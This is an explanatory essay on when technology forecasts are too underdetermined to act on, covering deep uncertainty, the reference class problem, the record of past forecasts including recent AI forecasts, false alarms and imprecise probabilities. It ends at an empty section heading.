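# When is a technology forecast too underdetermined to act on?

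## What makes a technology forecast underdetermined?

A technology forecast is a statement about whether or when a technology will appear, or what it will do once people use it. Governments and companies rely on such forecasts when they fund research, plan infrastructure or write safety rules for products that are not yet on sale. Many forecasts include a probability, such as a 20% chance that some machine will be on the market by a certain year. Decision-makers can use that probability to judge whether the forecast justifies acting, so it matters a good deal how the forecaster arrived at it.

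A forecast is underdetermined when the available evidence fits several models that give very different probabilities. "Model" is meant broadly here. In *Defining Uncertainty*, a paper on how analysts should describe uncertainty to policymakers, Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003) use the word for anything from a computer program to a sketch of boxes and lines showing which things affect which. An analogy with an earlier invention is also a model in this sense, because it turns knowledge of the past into an expectation about the new technology.

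### Wide forecasts and underdetermined ones

A forecast can be very uncertain without being underdetermined. One example is the forecast for the asteroid 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile first observed in December 2024. By late January 2025, its probability of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 had risen above 1%, the notification threshold of the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN, *2024 YR4*). A month later, NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) put that probability at 0.004% and the probability of hitting the Moon at 1.7%. The lunar probability later rose to about 4%. In March, NASA (2026) ruled out that collision too, because new observations from the James Webb Space Telescope showed that the asteroid should pass the Moon at a distance of 21,200 km.

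The estimates changed a lot, but nobody had to change a theory. NASA attributed the last revision to more precise knowledge of where the asteroid will be, not to a change in its path. Everyone agreed on the model of how bodies move and was uncertain only about the asteroid's position, so each batch of observations narrowed the range of possible positions for everyone.

When a forecast is underdetermined, two analysts can have the same evidence, make no arithmetic errors, and still arrive at 3% and 30% because they interpret the evidence through different models. New data help only where the two models predict different data. Walker and colleagues call this model structure uncertainty, meaning that any one of many formulations might plausibly represent the system, or none might. They warn that error bars calculated within a model depend on the model being roughly right. A forecast can therefore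 look precise and still be underdetermined, as when one model gives 2 to 4%, another gives 25 to 35%, and the evidence favors neither.

A Bayesian, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief, may object that the distinction is superficial, because weighting the models produces a single probability. Equal weights on 3% and 30%, for example, give 16.5%. But the weights are themselves probabilities, and evidence that is insufficient to choose between the models is also insufficient to set their weights. Favouring the low model by nine to one gives 5.7%, while favouring the high model by the same ratio gives 27.3%.

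### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Discussions of this subject usually start with the American economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) wanted to explain why businesses make profits at all, and his answer depended on what they can and cannot calculate. Champagne producers lose a nearly constant proportion of their bottles to bursting, so they treat the loss as a cost and pass it on in the price. Similarly, nobody can tell which building will burn, but a fire insurer with enough policies knows roughly how many will. Knight called this measurable kind of uncertainty "risk" and kept the word "uncertainty" for the kind that cannot be measured, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty.

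Knight's example of the second was a manufacturer considering whether to expand a factory. He wrote that this situation is "so entirely unique" that there are too few similar cases to tabulate. The manufacturer still makes an estimate and judges how far to trust it. Knight insisted that these are separate judgements and that what people do depends on both.

Later analysts widened the idea to include disagreement and questions of value. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research institute RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the models that describe a system, the probabilities of its key variables, or the value of the outcomes. Under this definition, two parties who agree on the probability that a dam will fail still face deep uncertainty if they cannot agree on what the valley below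 is worth.

Underdetermination is narrower, because it concerns only how evidence bears on a probability. A forecast can be underdetermined even when forecasters agree on it. If the members of a committee all happen to prefer the same model, they will report a consensus, even though the evidence is still just as compatible with the models they did not choose.

Uncertainty also comes in degrees. Walker and colleagues proposed a scale in 2003 that runs from determinism through statistical uncertainty, scenario uncertainty and recognised ignorance to total ignorance. A decade later, in the encyclopedia entry *Deep Uncertainty*, Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel put five levels between complete certainty and total ignorance. The table gives their levels, with illustrations.

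| Level | What analysts can offer | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A clear enough future | One forecast, with small adjustments to test it | Next week's post deliveries |
| 2. Alternate futures with probabilities | A statistical range, or scenarios with probabilities | House fires in a large city next year; the path of 2024 YR4 |
| 3. Alternate futures with ranking | Several scenarios in order of likelihood, without numbers | Demand for air travel under three assumptions about economic growth |
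| 4. A multiplicity of futures | Several plausible scenarios in no order | A technology for which rival models fit the evidence equally well |
| 5. An unknown future | Only the admission that they do not know | An event that no one had thought to list |

Most underdetermined forecasts belong at level 4, and some belong at level 3, where analysts can at least say which model seems likelier. More research may not move a forecast up the table. Telescopes reduced the uncertainty about the asteroid within its own level, but Walker and colleagues point out that new knowledge can also increase uncertainty when it reveals complications that earlier work had missed. They also list technological surprise, meaning breakthroughs and unforeseen side effects, among the kinds of variability that further study may fail to reduce. Waiting is sometimes sensible, but it may not produce better evidence.

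### Three sources of a probability

A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting past cases, deducing the number from a theory, or offering a judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor give this account in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The paper argues against the use of AI extinction estimates in government, but the account applies to any subject. Knight had earlier sorted probabilities in much the same way, calling them statistical, *a priori* and estimates.

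A car insurer estimates an applicant's risk by counting how often similar drivers crashed, according to their accident records. Those drivers are the reference class, and their crash rate is the base rate. Another insurer with different records might get a somewhat different answer. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest a difference of perhaps 20%, which insurers can tolerate.

We can deduce a probability without records of past outcomes. Anyone who knows that a die is perfect can calculate that a six has one chance in six, and Knight thought it would be ridiculous to throw the die a few hundred thousand times to find out. But the calculation depends on the die being perfect. If someone has loaded it, the calculation is wrong, and only throwing the die will show that.

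When records are thin and there is no theory to use, forecasters rely on judgement. They consider everything that seems relevant and name a figure. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a judgement still needs past cases or a theory behind it, and that calling it a judgement only excuses the forecaster from identifying either. Knight had a higher opinion of judgement. He observed that people form fairly sound opinions of their own and one another's capacity to judge by looking at how earlier judgements turned out. The reference class is then one person's past predictions, and a good record gives some statistical grounds for trusting the next one.

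Both positions have some merit, and the difference between them matters most for new technologies. Knight himself noted that a person's record covers a more or less definite field. Narayanan and Kapoor give the extreme example of a forecaster who predicts elections accurately and then predicts that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe the alien prediction because of the election record. Forecasting a technology without precedent falls somewhere between these two cases, and forecasters would have to show how far their record on other questions applies to it.

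### The reference class problem

Counting past cases requires a judgment about which cases to count, even though it looks like the most objective of the three methods. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the standard modern treatment of this difficulty, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) explains that any event falls under many descriptions and that its probability can change with the description. A man of fifty may also be a non-smoker, a miner and a resident of Leeds, and each of those groups has its own death rate.

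Philosophers had mostly treated this as a defect of the theory that defines probability as frequency. Hájek argued that the rival theories either have versions of the same problem or avoid it by providing too little guidance. For example, a theory that requires only consistent beliefs permits almost any number and leaves unclear why a person should act on one. Hájek then separated the question of what an event's probability really is from the question of which description of the event a person should rely on when making up their mind. He answered the first by arguing that an event has a probability only given some description. He conceded that the second remains, and it is the one a minister or regulator faces.

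A forecast can depend heavily on the choice of reference class, as an invented example shows. Suppose an energy ministry wants to know whether a new battery chemistry that works in the laboratory will be on sale within ten years. One analyst collects 40 earlier chemistries that reached a working prototype and finds that 12 went on sale in that time, a base rate of 30%. A second analyst notices that the new battery needs a manufacturing process that nobody has run at industrial scale, and collects 200 laboratory products that had the same problem. Six of them reached the market, a base rate of 3%. The new battery belongs to both classes, and both analysts made a reasonable choice.

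The overlap, meaning earlier batteries that also needed an unproven process, may contain too few cases to show which rate is right. Suppose there are two, and both failed. Two failures in two attempts would happen 49% of the time if the true success rate were 30%, and 94% of the time if it were 3%. The overlap therefore favours the lower rate by slightly less than two to one, which is far too weak to settle a tenfold disagreement.

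Forecasters generally have to choose between a narrow reference class with few cases and a broad one whose cases may be less like the one in question. As Knight remarked, it is always possible to form a class if one interprets similarity loosely enough. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that the problem is easier when making predictions about many individuals at once, and that purely statistical tools can then reduce it efficiently. They add that these tools cannot solve it for an individual case, so the tools help an insurer with a million drivers much more than a ministry assessing one battery.

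### Asteroids, and machines that nobody has built

Lack of precedent does not by itself make a forecast underdetermined. No one in recorded history has seen a kilometre-wide asteroid strike the Earth, yet astronomers roughly agree on how often such strikes happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that catastrophes have no reliable probabilities, but they make an exception for asteroid impacts. They emphasise the extrapolation from thousands of small impacts to large ones. *Refinement of Bolide Characteristics from Infrasound Measurements* (2017) describes satellite counts in which an object about a metre across arrives every one to two weeks. It also describes a power law between energy and frequency, in which each tenfold rise in energy cuts the frequency by the same factor.

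A forecast that extrapolated from fireballs alone to kilometre-wide rocks would be underdetermined. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) found that a power law describes fireball energies well over about three orders of magnitude. A log-normal curve, which eventually falls faster, also passed the test over roughly the same range, though the power law did better. A kilometre-wide rock carries about a billion times the energy of a metre-wide one at the same speed and density, and the two curves would diverge over that distance.

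Astronomers can fill this gap by counting large asteroids with telescopes and calculating their chances of hitting the Earth. *Debiased albedo distribution for Near Earth Objects* (2020) starts from about 1,000 near-Earth objects more than a kilometre across, each with an average calculated chance of 1.33 × 10⁻⁹ per year of hitting the Earth. Multiplying the two gives about 1.33 × 10⁻⁶ impacts per year, or one every 754,000 years. *NEOMOD 3* (2024) uses a different population estimate and different impact probabilities, and gets one every 570,000 to 660,000 years. The longest of these intervals is about a third longer than the shortest.

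For asteroids over 140 metres, the same model gives one impact every 19,000 to 24,000 years. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, used an earlier version of the model to estimate the frequency for that size and found such an impact more likely than a given person being struck by lightning. For objects over 10 metres, however, the methods disagree by a factor of four. *NEOMOD 3* implies about 40 years between impacts, while fireball counts imply about 10. That gap is fairly small, and astronomers could narrow it with further counts.

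A space elevator would be a cable running from the equator to beyond geostationary orbit, which vehicles could climb. We can use physics to calculate how strong the cable must be, but not how quickly laboratories will learn to make it or how likely a government is to pay for it. There are no small space elevators to count, so a forecaster could turn to giant construction projects, materials that set records in laboratory samples, or space schemes that nobody funded. Each class would give a different estimate, and none would provide much evidence about the hardest step. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same complaint about AI, where the unknowns lie in technological progress and governance rather than in a physical system. Unlike asteroids, people also react to forecasts, by investing or by passing laws.

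Few technologies are as isolated as that. When the electric ferry was new, batteries, motors and ferries were already in use. A forecast is more underdetermined the more its outcome depends on a step no one has taken, rather than on parts and processes with a track record.

### Uncertainty, choice and the cost of error

Showing that a forecast is underdetermined does not settle whether to act on it. People debating new technologies often conflate three questions: how uncertain the forecast is, whether a different probability would change the choice, and how bad a mistake in either direction would be.

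The ministry's battery forecast is equally uncertain whatever decision it informs, but the analysts' disagreement matters only for some decisions. Requiring the laboratory to share its fire-test results is cheap and makes sense whether the battery has a 3% or a 30% chance, so the analysts don't need to agree. Cancelling a planned gas power station because the battery may replace it is worthwhile only if the battery's chance exceeds a threshold probability. If that threshold is 60%, both analysts oppose cancellation and their disagreement still doesn't matter. If it is 10%, the decision depends on which analyst is right, and the evidence cannot settle that.

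The consequences of error are another separate matter. A ministry that cancels the power station and never gets the battery may face blackouts, while one that builds the station and then gets the battery will own an expensive plant it hardly uses. These mistakes differ in size and may affect different people. In discussing the precautionary principle, which concerns acting against possible harm before it is proven, Walker and colleagues ask three questions that a better forecast would not answer: what level of certainty should justify curbing an activity, who should bear the burden of proof, and who should run the risks of a wrong decision.

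Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that expert advice built on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when uncertainty is deep. The battery example suggests one way this could happen: people who disagree about the power station argue over whether the probability is 3% or 30%, and neither side can win. The asteroid network's 1% threshold avoided this problem because crossing it led to a notification and more telescope time. With the same probability and the same evidence, a rule that launched a deflection mission at 1% would have needed a much stronger justification.

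## How often have long-range technology forecasts and warnings been right?

When a forecast has neither a base rate nor a tested theory behind it, a decision-maker can still check how similar forecasts have turned out. Knight thought a good record gave grounds for trusting one person's judgement, and the same might be true of a whole kind of forecast. If people who predicted new technologies ten or twenty years ahead were mostly right, that is some reason to act on the next prediction. But checking this requires a record of past forecasts and their outcomes, and few people have kept one.

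### Old forecasts checked against events

Analysts at the Tauri Group, an American consultancy that later became part of Bryce, made the largest efforts to evaluate past forecasts. Working at first for the US Department of Defense, they collected old forecasts, discarded those too vague to check, and looked for evidence of whether and when each predicted event happened.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of a forecast and found that only its method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecast dates were too early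 about as often as they were too late. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the original project checked 310 forecasts and a 2012 extension checked 1,055. In the extension, six of the eight forecasting methods beat a theoretical random guess.

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study funded by the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Mullins (2018) checked 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. They came from 16 documents dating from 1964 to 2000, including *The Limits to Growth* and the first assessment by the UN's climate panel. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years. About 35% of all the forecasts succeeded, compared with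 37% of those about technology and 18% of those about the economy.

Mullins found no decline in accuracy beyond ten years. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at eleven to twenty, and 36% at more than twenty. The scoring rule may explain part of this, because it allows larger errors for longer forecasts. A thirty-year forecast can miss by nine years and still count as a success.

The differences between methods are also hard to interpret. Trend extrapolation succeeded 48% of the time and expert opinion 16%, but 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND study, and half of the 80 extrapolations came from a UN study of urban and rural populations. The gap could just mean that populations are easier to predict than inventions. Some of the RAND forecasts were also very loosely worded. One was that the military would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984,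 a description that already fitted the bazooka of 1942.

Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study for Open Philanthropy, found it difficult to learn from because forecasters had rarely stated how confident they were (*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, 2019). A forecaster who is right 35% of the time is perfectly calibrated if they claimed 35% confidence, but badly overconfident if they claimed 90%. Muehlhauser was also unconvinced by the comparison with random guesses, which both Fye and colleagues and Mullins used, because a forecaster can get a good record by choosing easy questions.

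In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) reported in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. The best-rated forecasts that Open Philanthropy lists include pervasive business use of computers, and the worst-rated include human hibernation for months or years. Even with hindsight, the panelists differed greatly in their ratings.

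### Judgement over 25 years

A better test would have people state probabilities in advance, on questions with clear answers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock put such questions to specialists and other educated forecasters in 1988 and 1997, and the answers to the 25-year questions were available by 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reported the results.

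The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that particular countries would conduct at least one nuclear test and then declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. Tetlock and colleagues gave each forecast a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

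On nuclear proliferation, specialists averaged 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, a difference that was not significant. Errors grew with the forecast horizon in both subjects, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for proliferation. The table shows the kinds of mistakes people made. Its last row is derived from the counts that Tetlock and colleagues published.

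| | Proliferation: specialists | Proliferation: others | Borders: specialists | Borders: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts above 50% where nothing happened | 23% | 45% | 24% | 27% |
| Forecasts below 50% where the change happened | 2% | 4% | 9% | 10% |
| Of forecasts about changes that did happen, share above 50% | 74% | 41% | 37% | 34% |

The low figures in the second row are less impressive than they look, because most countries did not change. The proliferation specialists were on the right side of 50% in 96% of their forecasts, but always predicting no change would have been right on about 92% of the same questions. The proliferation specialists did far better than everyone else in the last row, which is a harder test.

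This is good evidence that judgement can be informative 25 years ahead, at least on some subjects. But the forecasters didn't have to predict an invention, because nuclear weapons had existed since 1945. A specialist in 1988 could look at which governments had reactors, weapons programmes and hostile neighbours, and compare them with governments that had already built a bomb. Tetlock and colleagues also chose questions about slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

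### The record on AI

Forecasts about artificial intelligence are more relevant to this question, and for decades they had a poor reputation. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 predictions of when machines would match human intelligence. Over a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts, and predictions that had already failed were similar to those that could still come true.

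Narrower forecasts did better. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when machines would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written after ChatGPT's release, judged their timing "just right" overall. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions an earlier review of 64 resolved questions, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected faster progress than occurred.

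Since then, most errors have been in the opposite direction. In a 2022 tournament mainly about extinction risks, participants also forecast scores on four AI tests. Superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong...?* The participants did not consistently underestimate technology, however. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

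Some AI forecasts were out of date almost immediately. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% when it was announced in December 2024, already above the median forecast for the end of 2025. Forecasts made after the announcement were much higher. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low.

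The broadest recent scoring is the writer Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which compares 18 months of forecasts with events up to October 2026. Several of the forecasts came from a panel that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The panel began with 339 experts, and superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. The table also includes the panel's figures for one software measure, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

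| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress: $38 billion | About $65 billion, at Anthropic |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most forecasters | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
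| Length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3 | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI published a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, in September 2026 |

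Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did better but were still too slow, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Forecasts would have been fairly accurate if they had allowed six to 18 months for what the leaders expected within six. But the order of the groups varies between questions. On software tasks, superforecasters expected slightly more progress than the experts for 2026, and they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected.

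Todd's own errors were large too. AI scores on FrontierMath reached 94% more than three years before Todd expected scores near that level, and Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a famous mathematics problem by the end of 2027. Most of the forecasts in Todd's revenue comparisons were also too low, though Todd's median of $225 billion for the leading companies' combined annual revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. For 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that forecasters in one survey had underestimated AI companies' total revenue by a factor of about two.

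One reason Todd gives for these errors is a small case of underdetermination. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 the evidence fitted both a lasting change of pace and a temporary burst. Todd often chose a forecast halfway between the two, which is a reasonable way to limit the error when nobody knows which model is right, but progress then followed the faster trend and these forecasts were too low. A mathematics score, a coding score and a company's revenue all depend partly on the same trend, so these misses are closer to one large surprise than to a dozen separate ones. A slowdown could have made the same people look too optimistic on nearly every question.

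Even one-year forecasts are often wrong. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, lists 33 of its 69 graded predictions as full hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a full-year forecast about software tasks, made in mid-January, that looked clearly too conservative by early March.

### From milestones to harms

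The recent record gives planners good reason to distrust claims that some AI ability is decades away. Researchers who had published at leading AI conferences expected AI to produce a major mathematical result around 2054, but OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution about 28 years earlier. A safety rule that takes three years to write should probably not depend on such an estimate.

Conclusions about harm are much harder to draw. If a dangerous use of AI requires an ability that arrives early, the danger can also arrive early, leaving less time to prepare. But for harm to occur, somebody also has to use the system in a damaging way or the system has to behave badly, and the safeguards have to fail. The milestone scores don't measure how likely those later steps are.

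In Todd's scoring, most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026, even though many badly underestimated what the systems would be able to do. Underestimates of benchmark performance are therefore not enough reason to raise a forecast of harm. The consequences are still not safe to ignore, since 18 months is short and a later effect could be large.

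The most ambitious AI forecasts have hardly any track record. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study of when AI might do most economically valuable work, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to test anyone's calibration. The 2022 tournament could not test forecasts of catastrophe either, because participants' accuracy on its short-range questions had no clear relation to their estimates of long-term risk.

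### Warnings and false alarms

A warning is a forecast of harm, so the history of warnings about other products might help. The best-known collection is *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in two volumes, in 2001 and 2013. *Late lessons* describes cases in which somebody noticed a hazard long before governments controlled it. For example, Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported harm from asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain did not complete its ban until 1999.

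Such cases show how damaging delay can be, but we can't use them to estimate how often warnings are right, because the agency chose hazards that had turned out to be real. For that, we would also need to count the warnings that proved false.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, Hansen and Tickner (2013) searched the literature for cases that critics had described as needless regulation of health or environmental risks, and found 88. After examining each one, they accepted only four, about 5%, as false alarms: the American response to swine flu in 1976, the restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, the fear that irradiated food would harm consumers, and the alarm over a maize disease called southern corn leaf blight. Many of the other cases involved real risks. Some were still scientifically unresolved, and in others the government had never regulated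 the supposed risk.

The count is a fair answer to critics who cite long lists of false alarms without checking them. But it doesn't show that 95% of warnings are right, because the 88 cases were examples that critics chose to write about, not a random sample of warnings or even of regulations. The count also excludes baseless warnings that officials ignored, because these could not qualify as regulatory false alarms.

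Suppose scientists issue 1,000 warnings, 900 of them baseless, and regulators are good enough at spotting the baseless ones that they act on only four of them. A later search for needless regulation will find four cases, even though 90% of the warnings were wrong. It would also find four if only ten warnings were baseless and regulators acted on four of those. Hansen and Tickner's result is compatible with a high or a low rate of baseless warnings. The result also depends on how one treats unsettled cases. Not counting them as false alarms is reasonable today, but some may turn out to be false alarms later.

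The four accepted cases also show that acting on a false alarm can do harm. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and stopped the campaign after some of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis.

### When success looks like a false alarm

It can be hard to decide whether even a single warning was right. Many twentieth-century computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake the year 2000 for 1900. Engineers warned that banks, power stations and hospitals might fail at midnight on 31 December 1999, a danger that became known as Y2K. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars, by common estimates, finding and fixing the faults. Very little went wrong when the date came, but the repairs may have been the reason.

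The quiet start to 2000 is consistent both with the view that Y2K repairs prevented serious failures and with the view that they were a waste of money. Sceptics note that Italy, Russia and South Korea prepared much less than the United States and had few serious failures. Defenders reply that some of those countries relied less on computers, and that all of them benefited when foreign suppliers repaired software they also used. Defenders can also point to faults that were missed, such as one in a hospital computer in Sheffield that miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results about the risk of Down's syndrome.

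Engineers could confirm the Y2K faults beforehand by setting a test machine's clock forward and watching an unrepaired program fail. They were still uncertain how far the failures would spread, from one computer to a company and from there to a power grid, and the repairs prevented anyone from finding out.

The same difficulty affects scoring any warnings that people heed. A safety agency might correctly warn the owners of 100 bridges that each bridge has a 40% chance of collapse without repairs. If the owners all make repairs that prevent three quarters of the collapses, 10 bridges fall instead of 40, and an auditor who compares the forecasts with the outcomes concludes that the agency exaggerated the danger fourfold. But 10 bridges would also fall if the true risk were 10% and the repairs achieved nothing, so the auditor would have the same figures in both cases.

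Some forecasts are self-defeating, because people respond to them by preventing what they predict. Vanston, in *Better Forecasts*, says that the best forecasts often do not come true for this reason. The National Academies likewise maintain, in *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. There is some truth in this, but it also gives bad forecasters an excuse, because anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can claim that the prediction prevented it.

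Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and expected this to continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the rate to a doubling about every two years. IEEE's *Technology forecasting* treats Moore's law as the standard example of trend extrapolation, and the prediction held for decades. But chipmakers also used it as a timetable. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps of the technical advances it would need and when, so that equipment makers could have their machines ready. A company that expected its rivals to keep to the schedule had a strong reason to keep to it too.

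It is therefore unclear how much credit belongs to the extrapolation and how much to the engineers and investors who organised their work around it. The same doubt may apply to the finding by Fye and colleagues that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, since computing had an unusually public timetable. Their data did not explain the difference. AI company leaders, whose forecasts did comparatively well in Todd's scoring, also control large budgets for making those forecasts come true. But belief in a forecast is not always enough to fulfil it. Officials who promoted nanotechnology with a forecast of a trillion-dollar market still had to wait for products.

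A forecaster can make scoring easier by predicting what will happen under each course of action. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional questions for AI, mainly because a government cannot tell from a single probability whether its choices would change the outcome. In the bridge example, the agency would publish one probability of collapse with repairs and another without. If some owners ignored the warning, the auditor could compare their bridges with the repaired ones, adjusting for the likelihood that owners of the worst bridges acted first.

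## How can a forecast be stated when no reference class fits?

An agency that publishes a separate probability for each course of action still needs a basis for those probabilities. If no reference class fits, the forecaster can still give a single number, give a range, or report how much of the evidence supports each outcome and how much is missing. The same evidence can lead a ministry to different decisions depending on which form it uses.

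### Betting rates and Ellsberg's urns

Bayesians hold that an analyst can always state a single probability, because we can find it by asking which bets the analyst would accept. Suppose a ticket pays €100 if the new battery chemistry goes on sale within ten years. If the analyst would buy the ticket at any price below €30 and sell it at any price above, the analyst's probability is 30%, whether or not any past cases support it. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring belief this way in 1926.

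The betting rates must also be coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. An analyst who would pay €30 for that ticket and €80 for one that pays €100 if the battery fails would spend €110 on the two and get back €100 whatever happens. But as Hájek objected, coherence alone permits almost any number, so it cannot settle whether the battery's chance is 3% or 30%.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg asked whether people act as if they had a betting rate for every uncertain event. He described two urns that each hold 100 red and black balls. One has 50 of each colour, and the other has an unknown ratio. Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but they would rather draw from the urn with the known ratio, whether the $100 prize is for red or for black. If that preference reflected probabilities, red and black would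 each have a probability below 50% in the unknown urn, which is impossible because every ball is one or the other.

Ellsberg's other urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. The table shows what four bets pay.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

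Many people prefer betting on "red" to betting on "black", but also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is likelier than black. Yellow pays the same under both bets in the second pair, so preferring "black or yellow" implies that black is likelier than red. No set of probabilities fits both choices. Together, the choices violate the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which an outcome that pays the same either way should not affect a choice.

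Ellsberg called the missing ingredient ambiguity, a quality that depends on the amount, reliability and consistency of the information behind a probability. He gave the results of research and development as an example of something ambiguous. His evidence was informal, but many people, including Savage, stuck to their choices after seeing the contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), later experiments often found the same pattern, though some suggest that it is rarer than people usually assume. The encyclopedia also mentions a rival explanation, that people may suspect whoever offers the bet of rigging the urn. The urn choices show that many people don't treat every uncertainty as a betting rate, but Ellsberg declined to say that they were right.

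### Ranges of probability

The philosopher Adam Elga argues against probability ranges in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), but he gives one of the best examples in their favour. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. It is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, and a faster computer would not help. Any exact answer seems more precise than the evidence supports.

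An imprecise probability is a range or set of probabilities used in place of one number. Its smallest value is the lower probability and its largest is the upper probability. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, red has a probability of exactly 1/3, while black has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee in which each member has exact probabilities. The members disagree about black and yellow, but they all agree that "black or yellow" has a probability of 2/3, so the set contains information that the separate bounds for black and yellow leave out.

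A probability range gives its user one price for buying a bet and another for selling it. An analyst whose range for the battery is 3 to 30% should buy the €100 ticket below €3 and sell it above €30, but can refuse to trade at prices in between. A Bayesian with a single probability has to accept at least one side of any bet.

A forecast's range can sometimes be calculated from the probabilities of its steps. Suppose the ministry's engineers give the battery's manufacturing process a 60% chance of working, and its lawyers put the chance of a safety licence at 70%. If nobody knows how the two events are related, the probability that both happen is anywhere from 30 to 60%. Multiplying the figures gives 42%, which is right only if the events are independent. Forecasts that multiply the probabilities of many steps in this way make that assumption repeatedly.

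### Belief, plausibility and the hidden faces of a die

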